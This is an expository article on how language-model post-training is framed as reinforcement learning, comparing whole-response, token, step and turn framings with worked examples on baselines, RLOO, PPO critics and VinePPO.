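# How language model post-training is framed as a reinforcement learning problem, and what each framing leaves out

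## The basic terms of reinforcement learning applied to a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Post-training comes afterwards and turns this text predictor into a system that answers questions, writes code and operates software tools. Since about 2022, a large part of post-training has been reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces responses, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

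RL is older than language models, and its vocabulary of states, actions and rewards comes from problems such as game playing and robot control. Anyone who applies it to a language model has to decide what each term refers to. An action could be a fragment of a word, a line of reasoning, a complete answer or one message in a long conversation. Researchers use all of these descriptions, sometimes for the same training run, and the choice affects which parts of a response get credit for a good score.

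### From text prediction to rewards

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software samples one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This continues until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response, or until the response reaches a length limit. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole response y with L tokens is a product:

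$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Pre-training raises these probabilities for text in the corpus. A model with no further training continues the text it is given, which often differs from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pre-trained, named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had full post-training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

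Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give the tokens of those responses a high probability. The objective is next-token prediction, as in pre-training, but applied only to the response. A person or another model must supply each response in full, and it is often much easier to judge finished work than to write it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical judgements: a correctness score for a final answer, a person's preference between complete responses, and a pass or fail from a suite of code tests. None of these identifies which token the model should have produced at any point, but reinforcement learning (RL) can still use them because it only requires a number, called the reward, for what the model did.

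The numerical reward can come from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on people's judgements, usually choices between two responses to the same prompt. Training with such a reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward can also come from an ordinary program that compares the answer with a known solution, runs the code against unit tests or checks the format. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some developers instead prompt a language model to judge the response. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model being trained moves away from a fixed earlier model.

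One model can go through several of these stages. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became the standard for RLHF, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, then 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, and then 31,000 prompts for RL. Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, and finished with a small RLVR stage on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 relied more heavily on RLVR. Its developers ran RLVR on reasoning problems until the gains levelled off, fine-tuned the model again on about 800,000 samples, and finished with a round of RL that combined checked answers with reward models for general preferences.

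### Decision processes

The standard formal model in RL is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by six components: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P, a reward function R, a distribution over initial states d₀ and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition function gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier states and actions do not help predict the next state.

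Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The transition is the physics of the room. The thermostat influences the temperature but does not control how fast the room warms.

In RL, the agent is whatever takes the actions, and in many problems it has no access to the full state. For example, a robot in a maze sees the corridor in front of it, but two corridors in different places can look identical. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers this case by adding a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) applies this definition to language models that use tools. At turn t,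 the environment is in a state sₜ, and the agent receives an observation oₜ that depends on sₜ. The agent chooses its action from the history hₜ, which contains all observations up to and including oₜ and all earlier actions.

For a model that repairs software, the state would include every file in the project, but the observation might be only the output of the last command.

In a contextual bandit, which is much simpler, a context arrives, the agent takes one action and receives one reward, and the next context does not depend on what the agent did. In the online advertising example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the web page is the context, the choice of advertisement is the action, and a click is the reward. The choice of advertisement does not affect which page comes next. The textbook treats an MDP as a POMDP whose observations reveal the state, and a contextual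 bandit as a POMDP whose states are also visible but arrive independently of the actions.

### Policies, returns and values

A policy π is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, written π(a | s). For a language model, the policy is the network, and θ stands for its adjustable parameters. An episode is one run from an initial state to the end. A trajectory τ is the record of the episode's states and actions, and the horizon T is the number of actions.

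The return from time t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode could go on forever, and it favours quick success. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Language model responses are finite, and Lambert and Yang et al. both report that γ = 1 is the common setting for these models. If each token counted as a step, γ = 0.99 would reduce a reward of 1 that arrives 500 tokens later to less than 0.01.

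The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy chooses all further actions. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Their difference is the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state. In any state, the advantages average to zero when each action is weighted by the policy's probability of choosing it.

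In a small example, the language model's vocabulary consists of A and B, there is a single prompt, and every response has two tokens. The policy produces A as the first token with probability 0.5. After A, it produces A again with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. After B, it produces each token with probability 0.5. The responses AA, AB, BA and BB therefore have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25. AB and BA earn a reward of 1, the other two earn 0, and γ is 1. The expected reward is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35.

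So the value at the prompt is 0.35. If the first token is A, the value falls to 0.2, the chance that B follows. If the first token is B, the value rises to 0.5. The advantage of starting with A is therefore 0.2 − 0.35 = −0.15, and the advantage of starting with B is +0.15. The differences are larger at the second position. After A, the token B has an advantage of 0.8 and the token A has an advantage of −0.2. Starting with A has a negative advantage under this policy, even though AB is a good response, because the policy rarely follows A with B.

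### The policy gradient and baselines

Training aims to change the policy's parameters θ to increase the expected return J(θ). Policy gradient methods estimate the direction of steepest increase from samples. They let the policy act, work out which change in the parameters would make each action more likely, and move the parameters that way in proportion to the return.

The derivation is short. J(θ) is the sum over all trajectories of their probability p(τ) times their return R(τ). Calculus gives ∇p = p ∇log p, so the gradient of J is the expected value of R(τ) ∇log p(τ). The logarithm of p(τ) splits into a term for the initial state, a term for each transition and a term for each action. Only the action terms contain θ, and the rest disappear when one differentiates. What remains is

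$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

This helps a great deal in practice because we don't need to know the transition probabilities or differentiate the reward. The reward can be the pass or fail result of a unit test.

Estimates from a handful of samples are noisy, however, and two changes reduce the noise without altering the average. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, explains both. Rewards that came before an action have no bearing on how good the action was, and their contribution averages to zero, so Gₜ can replace R(τ). One can also subtract a baseline b(sₜ), any number that depends on the state but not on the action the policy happened to sample:

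$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \bigl(G_t - b(s_t)\bigr)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The average stays the same because probabilities sum to 1. In any state,

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

If a parameter change makes one action more likely, it must make others less likely by the same total amount, so the changes still sum to zero when each is multiplied by the same constant.

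We can check this by hand in the two-token model. A single parameter u, currently 0, sets the probability that the first token is A to 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). At u = 0, the derivative of the first token's log-probability with respect to u is +0.5 if the token is A and −0.5 if it is B. Each response contributes to the gradient its probability times its reward (or its reward minus the baseline) times this derivative. The last column uses the expected reward, 0.35, as the baseline.

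| Response | Probability | Reward | Rate | Contribution, no baseline | Contribution, baseline 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.40 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.07 |
| AB | 0.10 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.05 | +0.0325 |
| BA | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.08125 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.04375 |
| Sum | 1 | | | −0.075 | −0.075 |

Both columns sum to −0.075, so on average training lowers u and makes B more likely as the first token. Without a baseline, a failed response such as AA produces no update, whereas with one it makes the policy less likely to choose A. The baseline also reduces the variance of an estimate from a single response from about 0.082 to 0.051.

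In RL generally, the most common baseline is the value function, which makes Gₜ − b(sₜ) an estimate of the advantage. The value function's exact values are unknown for a real model, so some methods train another network to predict them. Others, such as GRPO, the RL method used to train DeepSeek-R1, sample several responses to the same prompt and use their average reward as the baseline.

Programmers usually implement this as a "loss" for standard software to minimise, but OpenAI warns that the name can mislead. The loss has the right gradient at the current parameters, for data that the current policy produced. After one update, the batch no longer comes from the current policy, so a lower loss on it does not guarantee a higher expected return.

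### Four ways to fill in the definitions

The formulas above do not define the state or the action. Lambert describes standard RLHF as a problem with no state transitions, where the prompt is the state and the completion is the action. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, likewise describe preference training as an MDP with horizon 1, and they use the POMDP only for models that act over many turns. Yang and colleagues treat the next token as the action. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, also start from tokens, but they note that the problem corresponds to a contextual bandit when the finished sequence receives a single score. They exclude conversation with a person, because the transition then depends on the person's reply.

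*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) divides an episode into turns, turns into segments, and segments into tokens. The horizon depends on which of these units is treated as an action. Zhang puts a single reasoning response at 500 to 30,000 tokens or more. Tasks with tools take 10 to 100 turns or more, and in one software-engineering set-up agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the whole response is the action, the two-token model has one state and four actions. If each token is an action, it has three states in which the policy must choose (the prompt, the prompt plus A, and the prompt plus B), with two actions in each.

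| Framing | State | Action | Transition | Reward | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | The prompt | The complete response | The episode ends | One score for the response | 1 |
| Token | The prompt and the tokens so far | The next token | Appends the token; no randomness | Usually 0 until the last token, then the score | Number of tokens in the response |
| Step | The prompt and the steps so far | A sentence, a reasoning step or another segment | Appends the step; no randomness | A score for each step, or 0 until the last step and then the score | Number of steps in the response |
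| Turn | The conversation so far and the condition of the user, tools or environment, partly hidden from the model | A full message, including any tool call | Appends the message and the reply of the user or tool; usually random | Usually 0 until the task ends, sometimes with partial rewards for progress | Number of messages from the model |

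## Treating the whole response as one action

The simplest way to write post-training as a decision problem gives the model one decision per prompt. The training software draws a prompt x from a collection D, the policy chooses a complete response y, a person or program scores the pair, and the episode ends. The objective is the average score:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

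This is a contextual bandit problem, with the prompt as the context and the response y as the action. The model still generates y token by token, but this framing treats the whole process as taking a single action.

### From machine translation to InstructGPT

Researchers in machine translation used this bandit set-up before RLHF reached language models. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler who plays one machine sees what it pays and learns nothing about the others. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) applied the idea to structured prediction, where the output has many interdependent parts, as a sentence does. The learner receives a source sentence, samples a translation and gets a loss for that translation alone, without ever receiving a correct one. This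 was attractive because ordinary users can rate a translation faster than they can correct it.

The 2016 experiment simulated those users with BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation. A system trained on proceedings of the European Parliament re-ranked its own candidate translations of news commentary, using feedback from BLEU but without access to the references. Its BLEU score rose from 25.8 to 27.1 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 28.5 for a system trained on references from the news domain. The researchers had warned that partial feedback should not be expected to beat full references.

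Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler applied the method to neural networks in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017). Simpler bandit tasks such as character recognition could be learned from scratch, but neural translation had to start from a trained model. They trained one on 1.6 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, then trained it further using only simulated scores. BLEU rose from 27.2 to 31.3 on news commentary and from 24.4 to 30.2 on TED talks. Fine-tuning on news references raised the news score further, to 33.3, but lowered the score on parliamentary text from 31.8 to 27.1, while bandit training lowered it only to 29.9.

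Learning from real people proved harder than learning from simulated ones. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, describe an earlier attempt to learn from 148,000 star ratings of translated product titles, which had disappointing results. Suspecting that the ratings were unreliable, they had 16 students rate 800 translations more carefully. They then trained a network to predict these ratings and used its predictions as rewards, as RLHF does with a reward model on a much larger scale. The translation system improved by more than one BLEU point.

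Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, cite this line of work, including *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017). Their reward is a function of a prompt and a whole response. Each of their two million episodes consists of one prompt and one response, and the discount factor γ is 1. They trained GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After only 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the trained model to the original at least 86% of the time.

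The algorithm, however, was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which for language models usually treats each token as an action. PPO trains a value function alongside the policy and limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives a reward for the entire summary but treats each token as a time step. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), calls the environment "a bandit environment", which presents a random customer prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. But the optimiser treated the response as a sequence, and the same paragraph of the paper adds a KL penalty at each token and a value function.

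### One procedure under several names

Researchers have not settled on a name for this framing. In 2016 Sokolov and colleagues distinguished their method from applications of reinforcement learning that used a sequence of states. A year later Kreutzer and colleagues called the same approach reinforcement learning on "one-state Markov decision processes". *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) follows OpenAI in calling the problem a bandit. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues start with the token-level description, note that its transitions are deterministic, and reduce it to a bandit with a starting state and a terminal state. Zhang and colleagues use their one-step MDP to cover rule-based checking of answers as well as learned preferences.

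A one-step MDP whose starting states arrive independently is a contextual bandit, so the two terms describe the same mathematical set-up. The choice of term matters more for the tools it suggests. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces modern RL to the Bellman equation, a recursive way of estimating how much reward is still to come. When the whole response is one action, there is no later reward to estimate, so a value function can serve only as a baseline, and other baselines require less computation.

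### REINFORCE and the leave-one-out baseline

With one action per episode, the sum over time steps in the policy gradient shrinks to a single term, and the return is simply the score of the response. With a baseline b(x), the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\bigl(R(x,y) - b(x)\bigr)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the REINFORCE update, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, R − b.

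A simple baseline is the running average of all rewards so far. Kreutzer and colleagues used it for translation, where it added about one BLEU point. However, it ignores differences in difficulty between prompts. If the running average is 0.5 and almost any response to an easy prompt gets a reward of 0.9, training reinforces even a poor response.

The leave-one-out baseline, which Ahmadian and colleagues take from a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues, avoids this by comparing responses to the same prompt. The policy samples k responses, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the other k − 1:

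$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(x,y_j)\right]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The policy samples the other responses independently of yᵢ, so using their average reward as the baseline contributes zero to the gradient estimate on average, as a constant baseline would. This method is usually called RLOO, for REINFORCE leave-one-out.

Suppose the policy writes four summaries of one post and the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

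| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | Difference | Weight in the update (difference ÷ 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Without a baseline, all four weights would be positive, and the update would push up the probability of even the two worst summaries. With the baseline, the update pushes up the probability of the first summary and pushes down that of the last two. The second gets zero weight because its score equals the average of the other three. If all four had scored the same, every weight would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to the update.

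One could also subtract the average of all four rewards, which is 0.4 here. This gives 0.6, 0, −0.3 and −0.3, the leave-one-out values multiplied by (k − 1)/k, which is three quarters here. GRPO starts by subtracting this group average.

Sampling several responses to a prompt stretches the bandit analogy. A visitor to a web page sees one advertisement, and nobody can rerun the visit with another. Sokolov and colleagues made a similar point about translation: scoring two outputs takes twice as much feedback as scoring one, and users may not provide it at all. RLOO is practical because a reward model or checking program has replaced the user and can score as many responses to a prompt as the developers have the compute to generate.

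### The "Back to Basics" experiments

By 2024 PPO was the standard algorithm for RLHF, but it used a lot of memory. It could require four networks to be loaded at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO's extra parts solved problems that RLHF did not have.

"Back to Basics" trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each combination of model and dataset, all the methods that used a reward model shared the same one. GPT-4 then compared each method's outputs on 1,000 test prompts with reference responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won. "Vanilla policy gradient" is a stripped-down token-level method that learns a baseline for every partial response.

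| Method | Action | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | Response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | Response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | Response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO with four samples beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points, but this is a poor test of the framing because the two methods differ in so many ways. The closest comparison is between REINFORCE and the vanilla policy gradient, where the gaps are 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. The whole-response methods therefore lost nothing by ignoring partial responses, though the results are only weak evidence that looking at partial responses did harm.

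PPO's deficit seems to come largely from its other parts. Its λ setting controls how much it relies on the value function's predictions (λ near 0) or on the reward the response finally earned (λ = 1). On the Llama dialogues, reward fell steadily as λ moved from 1 towards 0. The predictions reduce noise but add systematic error, and the paper concluded that this trade-off was not worthwhile in RLHF. PPO's limit on large updates affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it helped slightly if at all.

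I would not put much weight on PPO's score of 32.0, though. Its responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so the PPO run seems to have gone badly.

RLOO outperforms plain REINFORCE both because it uses more samples and because it has a better baseline. Comparing RLOO with RAFT, which samples several responses and fine-tunes only on the best, is a better test of how to use those samples. Averaged over the three pairings, RLOO's win rate was 61.3% with two samples and 61.9% with four, against 56.1% and 59.5% for RAFT. The low-scoring responses that RAFT discards are evidently useful for training.

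The study did not check GPT-4's verdicts against human ones or examine what happens when a policy exploits errors in the reward model. Training used a context of 512 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about responses thousands of tokens long. DeepSeek-R1's later training with GRPO shows that baselines from sampled responses can work for longer responses, but it was not a controlled rerun of this comparison.

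### A bandit with 10^5107 arms

Keeping a separate estimate for each arm does not work when each arm is a whole response, because the learner could try almost none of them. A publisher choosing among twenty advertisements can show each one thousands of times and count the clicks. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 1,000 positions to fill has 128,000^1000 possible responses, or about 10^5107. Even the 24-token continuations in the 2019 experiments, with a vocabulary of 50,257, allowed about 10^113 responses, and training covered only two million episodes. Sokolov and colleagues had already noted that existing contextual bandit algorithms treated the problem as classification and did not scale easily to outputs of this kind.

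Learning is possible because the model uses the same parameters to produce every response. An update that makes one clear summary more likely also changes the probabilities of an enormous number of similar summaries, including those of posts the model has not seen. These changes can make the model better or worse.

The starting model also matters. A pre-trained and fine-tuned model puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens at each position, so it samples from a tiny and mostly sensible part of the space of possible responses. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute REINFORCE's reputation for failing on language to experiments that began with random or weak models.

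If the starting model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, the probability that four samples include at least one correct answer is about 19%. If it answers correctly one time in a million, the probability is 0.0004%. With a pass-or-fail reward, nearly every group of four then contains only failures, so the leave-one-out weights are zero and the compute is wasted.

### What the single score keeps and loses

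Treating the whole response as one action means the objective scores exactly what the evaluators judged, which was finished responses. Nobody has to assign a value to a partial response. This is an advantage over a method that relies on a network's estimates of the value of unfinished text.

This framing cannot express which part of the response earned the score. In the two-token example, the response AB earns 1 against an expected reward of 0.35, so a whole-response update multiplies both tokens' gradients by +0.65. But the advantage of starting with A was −0.15, and the advantage of following it with B was +0.8. The update credits each token with the sum of the two. Over many samples these errors average out, and training still makes A less likely as the first token, but the update from this one sample makes A more likely. If a 1,000-token response contains a single decisive mistake, the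 update applies the same penalty to the other 999 tokens, most of which may have been fine.

Human raters have a similar difficulty. The students in the 2018 translation study told Kreutzer and colleagues that long sentences with very few but essential errors were among the hardest to rate on a five-point scale. Whatever rating a student chose, it gave the learner no information about where the error was.

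The framing also treats the interaction as ending with the response. Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete "the old report" and the folder contains three old reports. Asking which one the user means is probably the best reply, but it helps only after the user answers. A single score reflects that benefit only if the evaluator considers the next turn, and an evaluator who wants the task finished may prefer a confident guess.

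## Treating each token as an action

A response consists of hundreds or thousands of token choices, which the bandit framing combines into a single action. The token-level framing makes each choice an action in a Markov decision process, so a learning algorithm can assign credit to parts of a response.

### The decision process

In symbols, the state sₜ consists of the prompt x and the first t − 1 tokens of the response, and the transition appends the next token yₜ:

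$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, y_t)$$

The episode ends at the end token or the length limit. The only reward is the final score R(x, y), and the discount factor is 1.

Appending a token is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling. The policy also determines how long the episode lasts, because the end token is one of its actions. Yang and colleagues point out that in classic RL, the environment usually determines when an episode ends.

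The possible states form a tree with the prompt at the root, and each state branches once for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 16 billion possible states after two tokens, so training rarely visits the same state twice once a response is under way. A more compact state, such as a summary of the text, would recur more often but might omit something relevant.

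Values have a simple meaning here. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, V(sₜ) is the probability that the current policy will finish correctly from that point, as *TPPO* (2026) notes. And because the next state is certain once the policy has picked a token, the advantage of a token is the change in value that it causes:

$$A(s_t, y_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

For the last token, the score R replaces V(sₜ₊₁). If we add up the advantages along a response, the intermediate values cancel and leave R − V(x), the advantage of the whole response.

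### Why the average update stays the same

The single-step policy gradient can be written token by token, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The token-level gradient uses the return Gₜ instead of R. With no discounting and a single reward at the end, Gₜ equals R at every position, so the two expressions are identical for each sampled response, not just on average.

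They agree only on average when the token-level method uses advantages. Take one position t. The state and the token fix ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ), so averaging over everything that could follow replaces R with its expected value, Q(sₜ, yₜ). V(sₜ) depends only on the state and is therefore a legitimate baseline. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_t,y_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[A(s_t,y_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

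Fresh samples matter because both averages are over responses from the current policy. Responses from an older policy are corrected with an importance ratio, and using a ratio for each token gives a different update from using one for the whole response. Setting γ to 1 makes the return the same at every position. Putting the reward at the end makes the two gradients match sample by sample. The averages would match even if rewards arrived along the way, as long as they added up to the same score, because a reward that comes before a token contributes zero to that token's average gradient.

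The equality does not require deterministic transitions. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) uses them in its derivation to remove the sums over possible next states. But transition probabilities do not contain θ, so they drop out of the gradient even when transitions are random, as when a search engine inserts random results between the model's tokens. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) states the resulting gradient without any condition on the transitions.

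Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) point out in *VinePPO* that determinism makes the advantage equal to a change in value. But when the model queries a search engine, the value may rise because the query was good or because the results happened to be helpful, so the observed change is only a noisy estimate of the query's advantage.

Cai concludes that a finished response is better viewed as one action. But the equality doesn't establish this, because it concerns averages, while training uses a limited number of samples.

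### Splitting the credit for one response

For the two-token example, the table splits each response's advantage between its tokens, using values of 0.35 at the prompt, 0.2 after A and 0.5 after B.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Whole response | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.40 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| AB | 0.10 | 1 | +0.65 | −0.15 | +0.80 |
| BA | 0.25 | 1 | +0.65 | +0.15 | +0.50 |
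| BB | 0.25 | 0 | −0.35 | +0.15 | −0.50 |

AB is the case already described, in which a response succeeds despite a poor first token and a whole-response update makes that token more likely. BB starts with the better token, but the update makes that token less likely. Together, these two responses account for 35% of samples.

Averaging over responses corrects the error. Of the responses that start with A, 80% end in A and get −0.35, while 20% end in B and get +0.65. Their average is −0.15, which is the advantage of starting with A.

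The price is noise. Recall the parameter u, which sets the probability of starting with A and whose true gradient is −0.075. With the whole-response advantage, one sample estimates this gradient with a variance of 0.051. Even the average of nine samples has a standard error of about 0.075, as large as the gradient itself. With the exact token advantages, every sample gives −0.075 and the variance is zero. (That it is exactly zero is a quirk of starting with A or B at even odds.)

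The noise can grow with the length of the response. Wei and colleagues show that, if the score is between 0 and 1 and the average squared gradient at each token is bounded, the variance of the whole-response estimate is at most proportional to the number of tokens. This is only an upper limit, but it suggests why exact advantages would help more with a long piece of reasoning than with a short summary.

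### PPO's learned value function

PPO's learned value function is a second network, called the critic. According to *Le Critique* (2026), the critic is typically a copy of the language model with an output layer that produces one number instead of token probabilities. It reads the prompt and a partial response and predicts the return that will follow. Training minimises the squared difference between this prediction and the actual return.

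When the only reward comes at the end, every prefix of a response is labeled with the final score. In the two-token example, the critic would be trained on the prefix A many times, with label 1 in a fifth of cases, and would learn 0.2. For real responses, it is usually trained on a long prefix only once, with a label of 0 or 1, and must estimate the probability of a 1 from similar prefixes. That probability also changes as training improves the policy.

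PPO can use these predictions as a baseline, or it can also use them as a substitute for the reward that eventually arrives. The substitution is called bootstrapping. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) controls how much of it takes place. It starts from the change in predicted value at each token, plus any reward:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

and adds up the later changes with shrinking weights:

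$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{L-t} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

The predicted value is 0 at the end of the response, so with γ = 1 and λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage estimate is R − V̂(sₜ). The critic is then only a baseline, and its errors add noise but no bias. With λ = 0, the estimate is the immediate change in predicted value and ignores what happened afterwards. This removes the noise from later tokens if the critic is exact, but otherwise the critic's errors directly affect the update.

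Suppose the critic in the two-token example predicts 0.6 after A, where the true value is 0.2, and is right everywhere else. The table shows the resulting estimates of the gradient for u.

| λ | Average estimate (true value −0.075) | Variance of one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.025 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | −0.025 | 0.015 |
| 0.95 | −0.070 | 0.046 |
| 1 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

At λ = 0 the variance is a fifth of what it is at λ = 1, but the poor critic biases the average enough to give it the wrong sign. Training would therefore make A more likely, and more samples would only make that more certain.

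A value such as 0.95, which looks close to 1, gives the critic a lot of influence over a long response. For a token 100 positions before the end, the final reward enters with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and the critic's predictions make up almost all the rest. One remedy adjusts λ to the length of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The final reward then has a weight of about e^(−1/α) at the first token of any long response. Wei and colleagues give this weight as 14% for α = 0.5 and 51% for α = 1.5.

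### How accurate the critics are

In *VinePPO*, an early direct check, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained language models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. To estimate the true value of a partial solution, they had the policy finish it 256 times and counted the successes.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's critic made predictions within 0.05 of the truth for at most 65% of partial solutions, and it often rated hopeless ones highly. When it had to pick the best of five next steps that the policy proposed from the same point, it did little better than chance (one in five) for most of training. Yet explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's fit, was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks. A critic can score well on that measure by separating easy problems from hard ones, even if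 it can't tell which of two continuations of the same solution is better.

VinePPO replaces the critic with more sampling. At each reasoning step, it feeds the partial solution back to the policy, samples nine endings and uses their average reward as the value. Every token in a step gets the same advantage. The value estimates are unbiased but noisy, with a standard error of about 0.17 when the true value is 0.5. The method must be able to restart from any point, which is easy when the state is text but hard when it includes a person's mood or a live website.

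VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, RLOO and GRPO with both models and on both problem sets. It matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and about two thirds with the larger, although each of its training iterations took up to five times as long. Because the PPO and VinePPO runs differed only in how they estimated values, and the settings had been tuned for PPO, this is good evidence that more accurate value estimates helped. It doesn't show that the method is practical for much longer responses. Sampling nine endings from each step of a 100-step response would mean generating as much text as roughly 450 full responses, assuming the endings average half the length of a full response.

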